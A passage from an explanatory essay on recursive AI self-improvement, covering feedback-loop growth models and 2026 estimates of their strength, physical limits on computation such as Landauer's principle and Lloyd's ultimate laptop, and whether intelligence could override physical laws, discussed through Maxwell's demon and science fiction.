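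To apply this to AI, modellers let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling $A$ lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. $L$ then grows in proportion to $A$, and the equation again becomes $kA^r$, with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is faster than exponential when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

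This process doesn't require any researcher to become more intelligent. Ord calls it an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. A million copies of one competent engineer can do a great deal, but they wouldn't necessarily have an idea that the engineer couldn't have. Ord suggests treating models of this process as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a model of how intelligence itself would grow.

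### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth should provide extraordinary evidence. His best-known reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they produced less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

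The models above already include this difficulty, as Thorstad acknowledges, and it doesn't always outweigh the gains from self-improvement. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a factor of roughly 2 million. The industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the better chips would have supplied far more than 18 times the effort. On these figures, $r$ is above 1, so Thorstad's example supports him less than it appears to.

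It doesn't show that chip-making would have exploded, either. New chips also need factories, equipment and a lot of money, and programs can't supply these just by running faster. This is Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks, the better of the two. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Waiting for experiments is an obvious candidate for that last tenth.

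This kind of bottleneck slows an explosion but doesn't make it harmless or small. Ord notes that if AI did nothing but make research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. AI might also work on the slow step itself. Thorstad has good reason to say that growth across many orders of magnitude would have to overcome every major bottleneck, but a few years of very rapid progress would not have to.

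Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess programs, and he finds similar results in weather prediction and protein folding. The chess example depends on the choice of scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in those odds. But Thorstad can fairly ask which scale matters. Transistor counts rose by a factor of 33 million in 50 years, and he says anyone who thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent should explain what that means and what such a machine could do.

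### The loop in 2026

Evidence from inside AI companies now allows a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it is not inevitable that AI ever will.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in people or computing power. Their answer combines three numbers:

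- Software efficiency and the effort that goes into AI research have both been roughly tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
- An increase in computing power by a factor of 2.7 goes with a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect.
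- The third number is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the third number, the gain in research productivity per point, to be at least 15 percent. That is a large gain by the standards of late 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

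Their rough estimate is 9 percent. It is based on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said AI had made them about four times as productive, and on a rise of 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4 percent.

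Suppose that someone makes AI software 10 percent more efficient. At the threshold of 15 percent per point, the better models add enough research effort to produce another 10 percent gain, and then another. At 9 percent per point, the second gain is about 5.5 percent and the third about 3, and the total is roughly 24 percent. Each system still helps to build a better one, as in Good's argument, but the gains shrink and the total stays small.

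The result holds even if the index is not a true measure of intelligence. If Epoch stretched its scale, the second number would go up and the third would go down, but their product would stay the same. A feedback loop can therefore be strong or weak even if nobody can say what "twice as intelligent" means.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 9 percent figure. It is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only a fifth and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would already be about 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests its researchers find the models much more useful than before. In a note from METR (2026), two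 of the economists who worked on the estimate describe it as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Fast progress alone is not good evidence that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, larger investments and more efficient software together increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold each year, which would bring rapid improvement even if AI contributed nothing to research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. But progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

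Sceptics expect friction to increase as AI takes over more of the work. According to the essay *Lossy self-improvement*, adding more computing power and AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste, so in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar "growth spurt", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms used to train a model and progress speeds up until the others hold it back. Ord warns that measurements taken over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens to the feedback later.

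Self-improvement could also produce runaway gains in some abilities but not in others. It needs AI to get better at AI research, much of which consists of tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing faster code. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration in such tasks is more likely than one in all tasks. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while progress stayed slow in work where good results are hard to recognise.

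## How much computation does physics allow?

A machine that keeps improving itself still has to run on physical hardware, like any other mind made of matter. Its memories have to be states of something, such as electric charges in a chip or connections between neurons, and these take up space. Thinking means changing those states, which takes energy and time. Combining two facts stored in different places takes more time, because a signal has to travel between them. Physicists have worked out limits on all of this that apply to every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, as long as the known laws of physics are right.

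### The speed of light

No signal can cross a distance $d$ in less than

$$t = \frac{d}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. According to the theory of relativity, some observers would see a faster signal arrive before it left, and two people who could send such signals could arrange for an answer to arrive before its question.

Signal delay matters even inside a single machine. Nvidia's H100 AI chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that light travels only 16 centimetres in one of those cycles. Light takes about 42 milliseconds, or 78 million cycles, to travel the Earth's diameter. To a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, that would feel like seven minutes. If the same mind were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would take 17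 minutes to cross it, which would feel like almost four months.

A mind that large could still do a huge amount of work by giving each part its own piece of a problem. But distant parts could rarely communicate, so it would behave more like a civilisation than a single thinker. Better cables can't remove the delay between them. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts notes that the typical distance between chips in a data centre grows with the square root of its floor area, so a site four times as large has at least twice the delay.

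### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat $Q$ of at least

$$Q = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025), modern computers use about a billion times as much.

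Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett explains the reason in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell ends in the same state whichever value it held. But the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else. It usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

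Reaching the minimum exactly would take infinitely long, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), although experiments have come close. In one test, physicists stored a bit in the magnetic direction of a molecule. They erased the bit by using a magnetic field to let the molecule switch freely between its two directions, then locked it into one.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but not for computation that erases nothing. A computer that replaces $y$ with $y + x$ can undo the step by subtracting $x$, so it has erased nothing. Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps like this, as long as it keeps a copy of its input. In theory, such a machine can use as little energy per step as its designer likes.

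In most designs, the energy a reversible computer uses per step approaches zero only as the machine slows to a halt. The computer also has to make no mistakes. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, points out that a computer which corrects its errors has to discard the information about them, and discarding each bit takes the full Landauer energy. Cooling the machine reduces that energy, but on Earth the refrigerator uses as much as the cooling saves. In deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, erasing a bit could take about 110 times less energy than in a warm room.

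### The Margolus–Levitin bound

A computer also needs energy to work quickly, even if it gives none of it off as heat. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system needs at least

$$t = \frac{h}{4E}$$

to change into a state that is perfectly distinguishable from the one it was in. $E$ is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, and $h$ is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of waves whose frequencies are proportional to their energies. The state changes only as these waves drift out of step with one another, and waves of low energy drift slowly.

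If each change of state counts as one operation, a joule of energy supports at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second in a long computation. A system that only alternates between two states can go twice as fast.

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass, including its power supply. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the reasoning behind Bremermann's limits, in part because he misread the quantum relation between energy and time. Even so, his number was close to the one the Margolus–Levitin bound gives. One gram of matter contains 9 × 10^13 joules by Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$, and the bound for that much energy is 2.7 × 10^47 operations a second.

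A limit on changes of state does not necessarily limit operations to the same rate. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose state is spread over many steps of its program at once, so completing one more step changes the state only slightly. However long the program is, the machine passes through only about three fully distinct states, and its speed for a given amount of energy can rise without limit. But its program counter needs a separate part for each step, so longer programs need bigger machines. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed. Both maximums appear to exist, so there is still good reason to think that computing speed has a limit, though its exact value is less certain.

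### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a maximum density of information. The number of bits $I$ in a sphere of radius $R$ that contains total energy $E$ is at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. If all the energy is in the form of mass, this comes to 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and would fit in a sphere with a radius of about 7 centimetres. A complete description of its physical state, down to the last particle, would therefore need no more than about 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

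Bekenstein's argument, which the encyclopedia article *Bekenstein bound* calls heuristic, relies on black holes. Physicists assign each black hole an entropy (a measure of hidden information) that grows with its surface area. If a box held more information than the bound allows, lowering it into a black hole would eliminate the box's entropy but raise the black hole's by less. Total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

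Adding matter raises the limit only until the computer collapses under its own gravity. Roberts estimates that a pile of roughly 10^37 GPUs, the kind of chip that runs most AI, would weigh as much as 150 million suns and collapse into a black hole. His estimate is generous because it assumes the pile would keep the density of an ordinary server. Cold matter cannot hold itself up beyond two or three times the mass of the sun, so the pile would begin to collapse at fewer than 10^30 GPUs. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who has sketched designs for very large computers, therefore had to find ways to support them against their own gravity, as well as ways to remove their heat.

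### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these principles to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules. At the faster of Margolus and Levitin's two rates, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, and Lloyd estimates that it could store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

Nobody could build the ultimate laptop. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. To use that energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its entire mass into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. No known material could contain that radiation, and the calculation assumes that someone could control the exact state of every part.

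Errors would be just as serious a problem. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts to correct the errors, slightly more than the sun's power output. To supply that power, it would have to convert about 4.5 million tonnes of matter to energy every second.

The computer would also be strange to program. Each bit could flip 10^19 times a second, but light would take a third of a nanosecond to cross the case, so a bit could flip billions of times before a signal reached it from the other side. Compressing the computer into a black hole would remove this delay, because a one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than a proton. But Lloyd calculates that it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, and he isn't sure that anyone could get an answer out of it.

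*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computations and a billion for those that run one step at a time. That would leave at least 10^41 operations a second.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second without exploding, but its memory would be slow to read. At a trillion bits a second, reading a small part of it, 10^23 bits, one bit at a time would take more than 3,000 years.

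### Chips, data centres and brains

Existing machines operate far below these limits. In September 2026, the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking by power capacity was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, that much power would be enough to erase about 3 × 10^29 bits a second.

If the same power all went to H100 servers, the site could run about 757,000 chips, based on Roberts's figure of about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. Each chip performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 7 × 10^20. Newer chips would raise that total, but cooling would take some of the power.

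| System | Rate per second | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | perhaps 10^14 to 10^18 | operations, on a very rough estimate |
| One H100 | 10^15 | 16-bit operations |
| 946 megawatts of H100 servers | 7 × 10^20 | 16-bit operations |
| 946 megawatts at the estimated limit for conventional chips | 4 × 10^24 | 4-bit operations |
| 946 megawatts at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^29 | bits erased |
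| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | changes to a single bit |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5 × 10^50 | changes to a single bit |

Part of the gap between the H100 servers and the Landauer limit comes from the many erasures involved in a single multiplication, not from waste. Conventional chips also use energy that Landauer's formula leaves out. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, since otherwise heat would randomly flip it too often. Sending one bit across a chip by wire takes far more, about 600 femtojoules, or 200 million times the minimum.

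They estimate that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. They report that efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach this limit by the mid-2040s. The estimate excludes reversible computers and is uncertain, because their range for the energy used by transistors alone spans a factor of about 3,000.

The figure for the brain is the least reliable in the table. A brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each synapse carries about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to between one and a thousand operations, the total is between 10^14 and 10^18 operations a second. The range is this wide mainly because nobody knows how many operations a signal is equivalent to.

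Landauer's principle gives a firmer upper limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it cannot erase more than 7 × 10^21 bits a second, however neurons work. The limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing, and Bennett notes that some of the chemistry in living cells, such as copying DNA into RNA, is close to reversible.

### A finite but distant ceiling

A finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Unless machines like Jordan's can escape the limits on density and signal speed, such a region can also change that information only at a finite rate, so any mind confined to it can do only a finite amount of computation in a given time. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that even the entire observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits stored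 in matter.

The same figures suggest that physics won't stop machines near the human level. One kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle do more than 10^19 times as much computing as a data centre that draws as much power as a city. Roberts sensibly argues that physical limits probably don't matter to people who see AI as a very powerful technology, but that they do matter to people who imagine an infinitely powerful god.

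Exponential growth can reach even a very high limit fairly soon. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. If the rate of 7 × 10^20 operations a second grew that fast, it would pass the ultimate laptop's in 50 years. Lloyd made a similar calculation in 2000 for computers that double in power every two years, and got 250 years. He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last. Since nobody could build the ultimate laptop, growth at either pace must slow well before reaching that limit.

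In 1979 Freeman Dyson proposed that a mind with a finite store of energy could have unlimited thoughts if the universe went on expanding and cooling forever. The mind would think for a while, hibernate for longer and longer periods, and use half of its remaining energy each time it woke, so it would never run out. As the universe cooled, the same amount of thinking would take less energy. Frank Tipler considered a universe that collapses. He argued that an uneven collapse would release unlimited energy, so that life could have infinitely many thoughts in the finite time before the end. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which counts against both schemes. If the acceleration continues, the collapse that Tipler's scheme requires will never happen. Dyson's mind would lose access to distant matter, and the faint radiation that accelerating expansion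 produces would keep the temperature from falling below about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. Erasing a bit would then always take at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store would allow only a finite number of erasures.

### Computation and intelligence

More computation does not necessarily bring proportionately more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that as effective computing power grows exponentially, the abilities of the best AI systems may grow linearly, exponentially, or at some rate in between. If each new step in ability took ten times as much computation as the last, even the 30 orders of magnitude between the H100 data centre and the ultimate laptop would allow only 30 more steps.

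The benefit also depends on the task. In a search where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, a computer 10^30 times faster can handle only about 100 more bits in the same time. It plays noughts and crosses no better than a phone, which can already play perfectly.

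## Could enough intelligence override a law of nature?

The limits on computation apply only to minds that obey the laws of physics. In some science fiction, a sufficiently intelligent mind would not have to obey those laws, and a few stories describe how it might escape them.

### Four stories

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question*, two technicians in 2061 ask a computer called Multivac how to reduce the entropy of the universe. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into heat that can do no useful work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe's total entropy never decreases. Multivac replies that it has insufficient data. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask a series of greater computers the same question and always get the same reply. After the stars and the people are gone, the last computer finishes comparing all the data ever collected, discovers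 how to reverse entropy and creates a new universe. It makes no new observations at this stage, and Asimov offers no mechanism beyond its analysis of the existing data.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer runs on chips that signal to each other faster than light through a fictional "Correlation Effect" that nobody can reconcile with known physics. When its owners threaten to close the project, the computer asks for their test data. In under a minute, it finds that decades-old assumptions about quantum mechanics are wrong and works out a better theory. It then runs a small experiment, corrects its estimate of a constant of nature, and makes a briefcase jump into the air.

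In a technical note, Williams explains that he had to assume the universe is a big computer so that the machine would have something to take control of. In his first outline, from 1982, getting from faster-than-light signals to that control took a couple of thousand years. The finished novel attributes all that work to one machine's intelligence.

In his 1971 story "The New Cosmogony" (*Nova kosmogonie* in Czech), Lem imagines a Nobel Prize lecture on why the universe is silent. The first civilisations arose billions of years ago, when physics differed from place to place. Each one spread its own physics outwards until it met its neighbours', and they eventually settled on uniform laws without speaking to each other. The limit on the speed of light is a rule of their game, because without it a player with more energy could strike the others first. Time runs one way so that no player can undo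 another's moves. The lecturer explains why the players wanted these laws but admits that nobody knows how they change the laws.

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* reverses the idea by having physics limit how intelligent a mind can be. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes a galaxy with four zones. Intelligence cannot exist near the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, which allows only limited AI and no faster-than-light travel. Further out, both restrictions lift, and the greatest minds live at the edge. According to *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, Vinge thought superintelligence was either boring or impossible to write about directly, and the zones let him keep it at a distance. Macmillan's *Zones of Thought*, the publisher's page for the series, calls the force that divided the galaxy a mystery.

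Roberts complains that extreme scenarios about AI, like stories, only have to be consistent with themselves, since they concern what is logically possible rather than physically possible.

### Three meanings of "overcome"

If overcoming a law of nature means breaking a true one, nothing can do it, since whatever happens is part of nature. Lem's players can change the speed of light, so in their universe a fixed speed of light was never a true law. The real laws are whatever determines which changes they can make, and Lem's lecturer says the players had to work within the properties of the matter that produced them. Vinge's zones are similar. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that the characters of his later novel *A Deepness in the Sky* have never left the Slow Zone and think its restrictions are just how the universe is.

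Overriding a law of nature could also mean doing something the known laws forbid, which would be possible if those laws were wrong. This happens in Williams's novel, and the idea is coherent.

Overriding a law of nature most familiarly means using known laws in ways that nobody foresaw. An aircraft stays up because its wings push air downwards, even though the Earth's pull at a cruising height of 11 kilometres is only about 0.3 percent weaker than on the ground. Lem made a similar point about technology in general in his *Summa Technologiae*, quoted in Lem.pl's *Black hole*, where he says that we may choose the end point, but nature determines how we get there.

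*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* accepts that no mind can override the fundamental laws of nature, but lists human feats that are easy to mistake for exceptions. Trevor Rainbolt, for instance, has identified a country from a photograph of nothing but blue sky. Commenters reply that the video of him shows only his best guesses and that his skill comes from practice. Both sides are probably right, and neither thinks he broke any physical laws. One commenter, however, objects to the claim that no mind can override the fundamental laws, suggesting that the laws of thermodynamics might be more an artefact of our models than a feature of reality.

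For more than 150 years, physicists have examined whether enough intelligence could override a law of nature, using the test case of an imaginary being whose only advantage is what it knows.

### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny door. A small being, later named Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules and opens the door only for fast ones coming from the left and slow ones coming from the right. The right side heats up and the left side cools down. An engine could run on the difference in temperature, and the demon could then start again. If opening the door takes no energy, the demon turns heat from a single source into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

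Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is statistical. The molecules could all end up on one side by chance, but even with 100 molecules, the odds against finding them all in the left half at a given moment are about 10^30 to 1. The demon is a greater threat to the law because it doesn't rely on chance. It seems to show that the law binds people only because they can't see individual molecules.

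### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. His engine is a box at a constant temperature $T$, and it works like this:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It looks to see which half the molecule is in.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by hitting the partition, will lift the weight.
4. The molecule pushes the partition to the end of the box, drawing heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it gives up.
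5. The demon takes the partition out, and the box is as it was at the start.

A single molecule in a volume $V$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/V$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The most work it can do as its space doubles is therefore

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT\ln 2$$

At room temperature, lifting an apple by one metre would take about 3.5 × 10^20 cycles, or 11,000 years at a billion cycles a second. But if the second law fails even slightly, someone could build more boxes to lift it faster.

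In each cycle, the demon learns one bit, which is whether the molecule is on the left or the right, and can use it to extract at most $kT \ln 2$ of work. A more intelligent demon could extract no more, because the answer to a question with two equally likely answers can only halve the space where the molecule might be.

### Paying for the bit

Szilard assumed that the second law holds and looked for the source of the missing entropy. According to *Quantum Information Theory*, he guessed that measuring where the molecule is must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Many physicists accepted some version of this for decades.

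In 1982 Charles Bennett showed that the demon can in principle make the measurement reversibly, without dissipating any energy. He found that the dissipation comes at the end of the cycle, when the box is back in its original state but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". Before the demon can record another result in the same place, it has to erase this one, which by Landauer's principle releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. According to *The physics of forgetting*, the erasure uses up all the work that the engine gained, and the surroundings get back exactly the heat they had supplied.

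A demon with a large blank memory could put off the erasure. With a trillion blank bits, it could run for a trillion cycles and gain about three billionths of a joule. But this would use up the blank memory by filling it with random results, and clearing them would take all the energy the demon had gained.

A demon might also try to compress its records before erasing them. If the partition is in the middle, the results are like fair coin flips, which no method can compress on average. If the partition is one-tenth of the way along, the molecule is in the larger part 90 percent of the time, so the record is fairly predictable and can be compressed to about 0.47 bits per cycle at best. But the molecule then usually has little room left to expand into, so the average work per cycle also falls to about 0.47 of $kT \ln 2$. Even the most intelligent demon possible would therefore use as much work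 erasing its records as it extracted, and a less intelligent one would use more.

### The charge of circularity

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton criticized this account in 1998 and 1999. According to *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory*, they objected that Landauer assumed the second law in deriving his principle, so nobody can use the principle to prove that the demon must obey that law. Earman and Norton presented this as a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system subject to the second law, it fails by assumption, and information adds nothing to the explanation. If it isn't such a system, Landauer's principle needs independent support.

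*Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* defends Bennett's claim that destroying information must release heat but acquiring it need not. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) offers a more useful reply to the charge of circularity, accepting it but finding another value in Bennett's argument. A complete demon could have any design, so it is hard to prove anything about all of them. Bennett reduced the question to whether erasing one bit can violate the second law, which physicists can study using mechanics alone. The paper acknowledges that one-bit memories are themselves often hard to model.

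There are rival explanations of why the demon fails. According to *Maxwell's Demon* (2026), Earman and Norton argued that random thermal motion would make a device delicate enough to detect one molecule rock uncontrollably. Marian Smoluchowski had made a similar argument in 1912 about a trapdoor on a weak spring, which would soon be as hot as the gas and flap open at random. *Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) reports that the physicist Ruth Kastner instead bases her explanation on the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, by which confining a molecule to one side produces entropy. The same paper reports that physicists widely accept Landauer and Bennett's explanation.

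Earman and Norton seem right that Bennett did not prove the second law. But that doesn't mean a demon could work, and most of this dispute is about why it can't. A few philosophers, including David Albert, argue that the laws of mechanics leave room for one, but nobody has built it. In 2010, physicists in Japan watched a microscopic bead jiggling in liquid. Whenever it happened to jump uphill, they used an electric field to stop it slipping back. The bead gained energy from random heat, just as Szilard's molecule does, but the camera and computer used far more energy than it gained.

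Maxwell's demon is the best-studied case of intelligence against a law of physics. Knowing more does help the demon, since it can turn heat into work where a being without that knowledge could not. But the demon's memory is physical, and once physicists include it in the calculation, there is no net gain in work.

### Revisions and surprises

The best argument for expecting more from intelligence is that known physics is incomplete. Physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, and they do not know what most of the matter in the universe is made of. When physicists filled earlier gaps in their knowledge, people gained enormous new capabilities.

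In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it going longer. He made an exception for sources not yet known. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old, and the missing source was nuclear fusion. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, still dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard, the inventor of the one-molecule engine, read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor built on that idea was running nine years later. Splitting all the atoms in one kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning about 2,700 tonnes of coal.

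Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of surprise by imagining the design for an air conditioner sent back about a thousand years, with instructions a good metalworker could follow. The builders could inspect every part and still be amazed when cold air came out, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. A liquid evaporates in pipes inside the room and absorbs heat. A pump then compresses the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives up the heat there and turns back into liquid. Yudkowsky argues that people might likewise see a superintelligence's whole plan and not understand why it would work.

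This is a convincing argument that a superintelligence could surprise us, but not that it could override a law. An air conditioner obeys the second law of thermodynamics because its pump does work to move heat from a cool place to a warm one. If the room is at 25 degrees Celsius and the street at 35, one joule of work can move at most about 30 joules of heat, and real machines manage perhaps three or four. Medieval builders lacked some knowledge, but they had no well-tested law or other good evidence that cold air could not come out of the machine.

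### What new theories keep

When physicists do have good evidence for a law, later theories make nearly the same predictions wherever that law has been tested. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for an airliner at 250 metres a second the two disagree by less than one part in a trillion. They have to agree closely, because a new theory that contradicted centuries of measurements would be wrong. Relativity therefore doesn't make it possible to build a bridge that Newton's mechanics rules out.

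Nuclear energy follows the same pattern. Burning a kilogram of coal reduces the total mass by about a third of a microgram. Chemists before Einstein believed that burning never changed the total mass, and their balances could not have detected so small a loss. Their law was very nearly right for the reactions they had tested, but fission, which they hadn't tested, reduces the mass of a kilogram of uranium-235 by nearly a gram. The conservation of energy still held after the discovery of nuclear power. Kelvin's estimate failed because the sun had an unknown source of energy, an exception he had allowed for.

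Revisions to physical law can also add restrictions. By Newton's mechanics, an electron with 15 million electronvolts of energy should travel at more than seven times the speed of light. In 1964 William Bertozzi, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the speed of electrons with that much energy and found that they moved at almost exactly the speed of light. Quantum mechanics added more restrictions. For example, it rules out copying an unknown quantum state perfectly, whereas nothing in the older physics prevented a perfect copy.

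According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a superintelligence "very likely won't overturn laws already known", so its inventions should look fairly familiar. It would still need an energy industry, for instance, and its engines would be no more efficient than thermodynamics allows. As evidence, the essay cites AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess far better than any person but mostly rediscovered openings people had used for centuries.

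The claim about laws is reasonable, but chess is poor evidence for it. AlphaZero's developers gave it the exact rules, so it could never have discovered that people had the rules wrong. A commenter adds that Go, which has far more room for strategy, gave a different result. This suggests that rich domains hold more surprises even when everyone knows the rules.

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know the physical laws that govern everyday life. He says experiments would have found any particle or force strong enough to affect ordinary atoms noticeably. If he is right, new laws will mostly concern extreme conditions, such as those inside black holes or in the first moments of the universe. That would make a discovery like nuclear energy less likely now than in 1900.

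Knowing the laws of nature is different from knowing everything they allow, so it would not make another invention like the air conditioner less likely. In 1986 two physicists at IBM found that a ceramic could conduct electricity without resistance at around 35 degrees above absolute zero, and within a year other researchers had found one that did so at 93 degrees. Many experts had expected a limit of roughly 30 or 40 degrees. No fundamental law had to change, but physicists still do not agree on how these materials work. Similarly, Roberts doesn't know whether physics would permit an AI to make artificial life by way of the internet or to simulate a person perfectly, and he recommends doing the calculations.

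### Changing the vacuum

Some people wonder whether a superintelligence could change the laws of nature, as Lem's players did. Modern physics contains something like this. In quantum field theory, empty space is a state of the fields that fill it, and those fields might have more than one stable state. The Higgs field, for example, gives electrons their mass. If it settled at a different value, electrons would have a different mass, which would change atoms and chemistry.

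In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated what would happen if our vacuum were only temporarily stable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A small bubble of a more stable vacuum could form by chance and would then expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Current measurements suggest that our vacuum may be of this kind, but with an expected lifetime far longer than the age of the universe. Undiscovered particles could change this conclusion.

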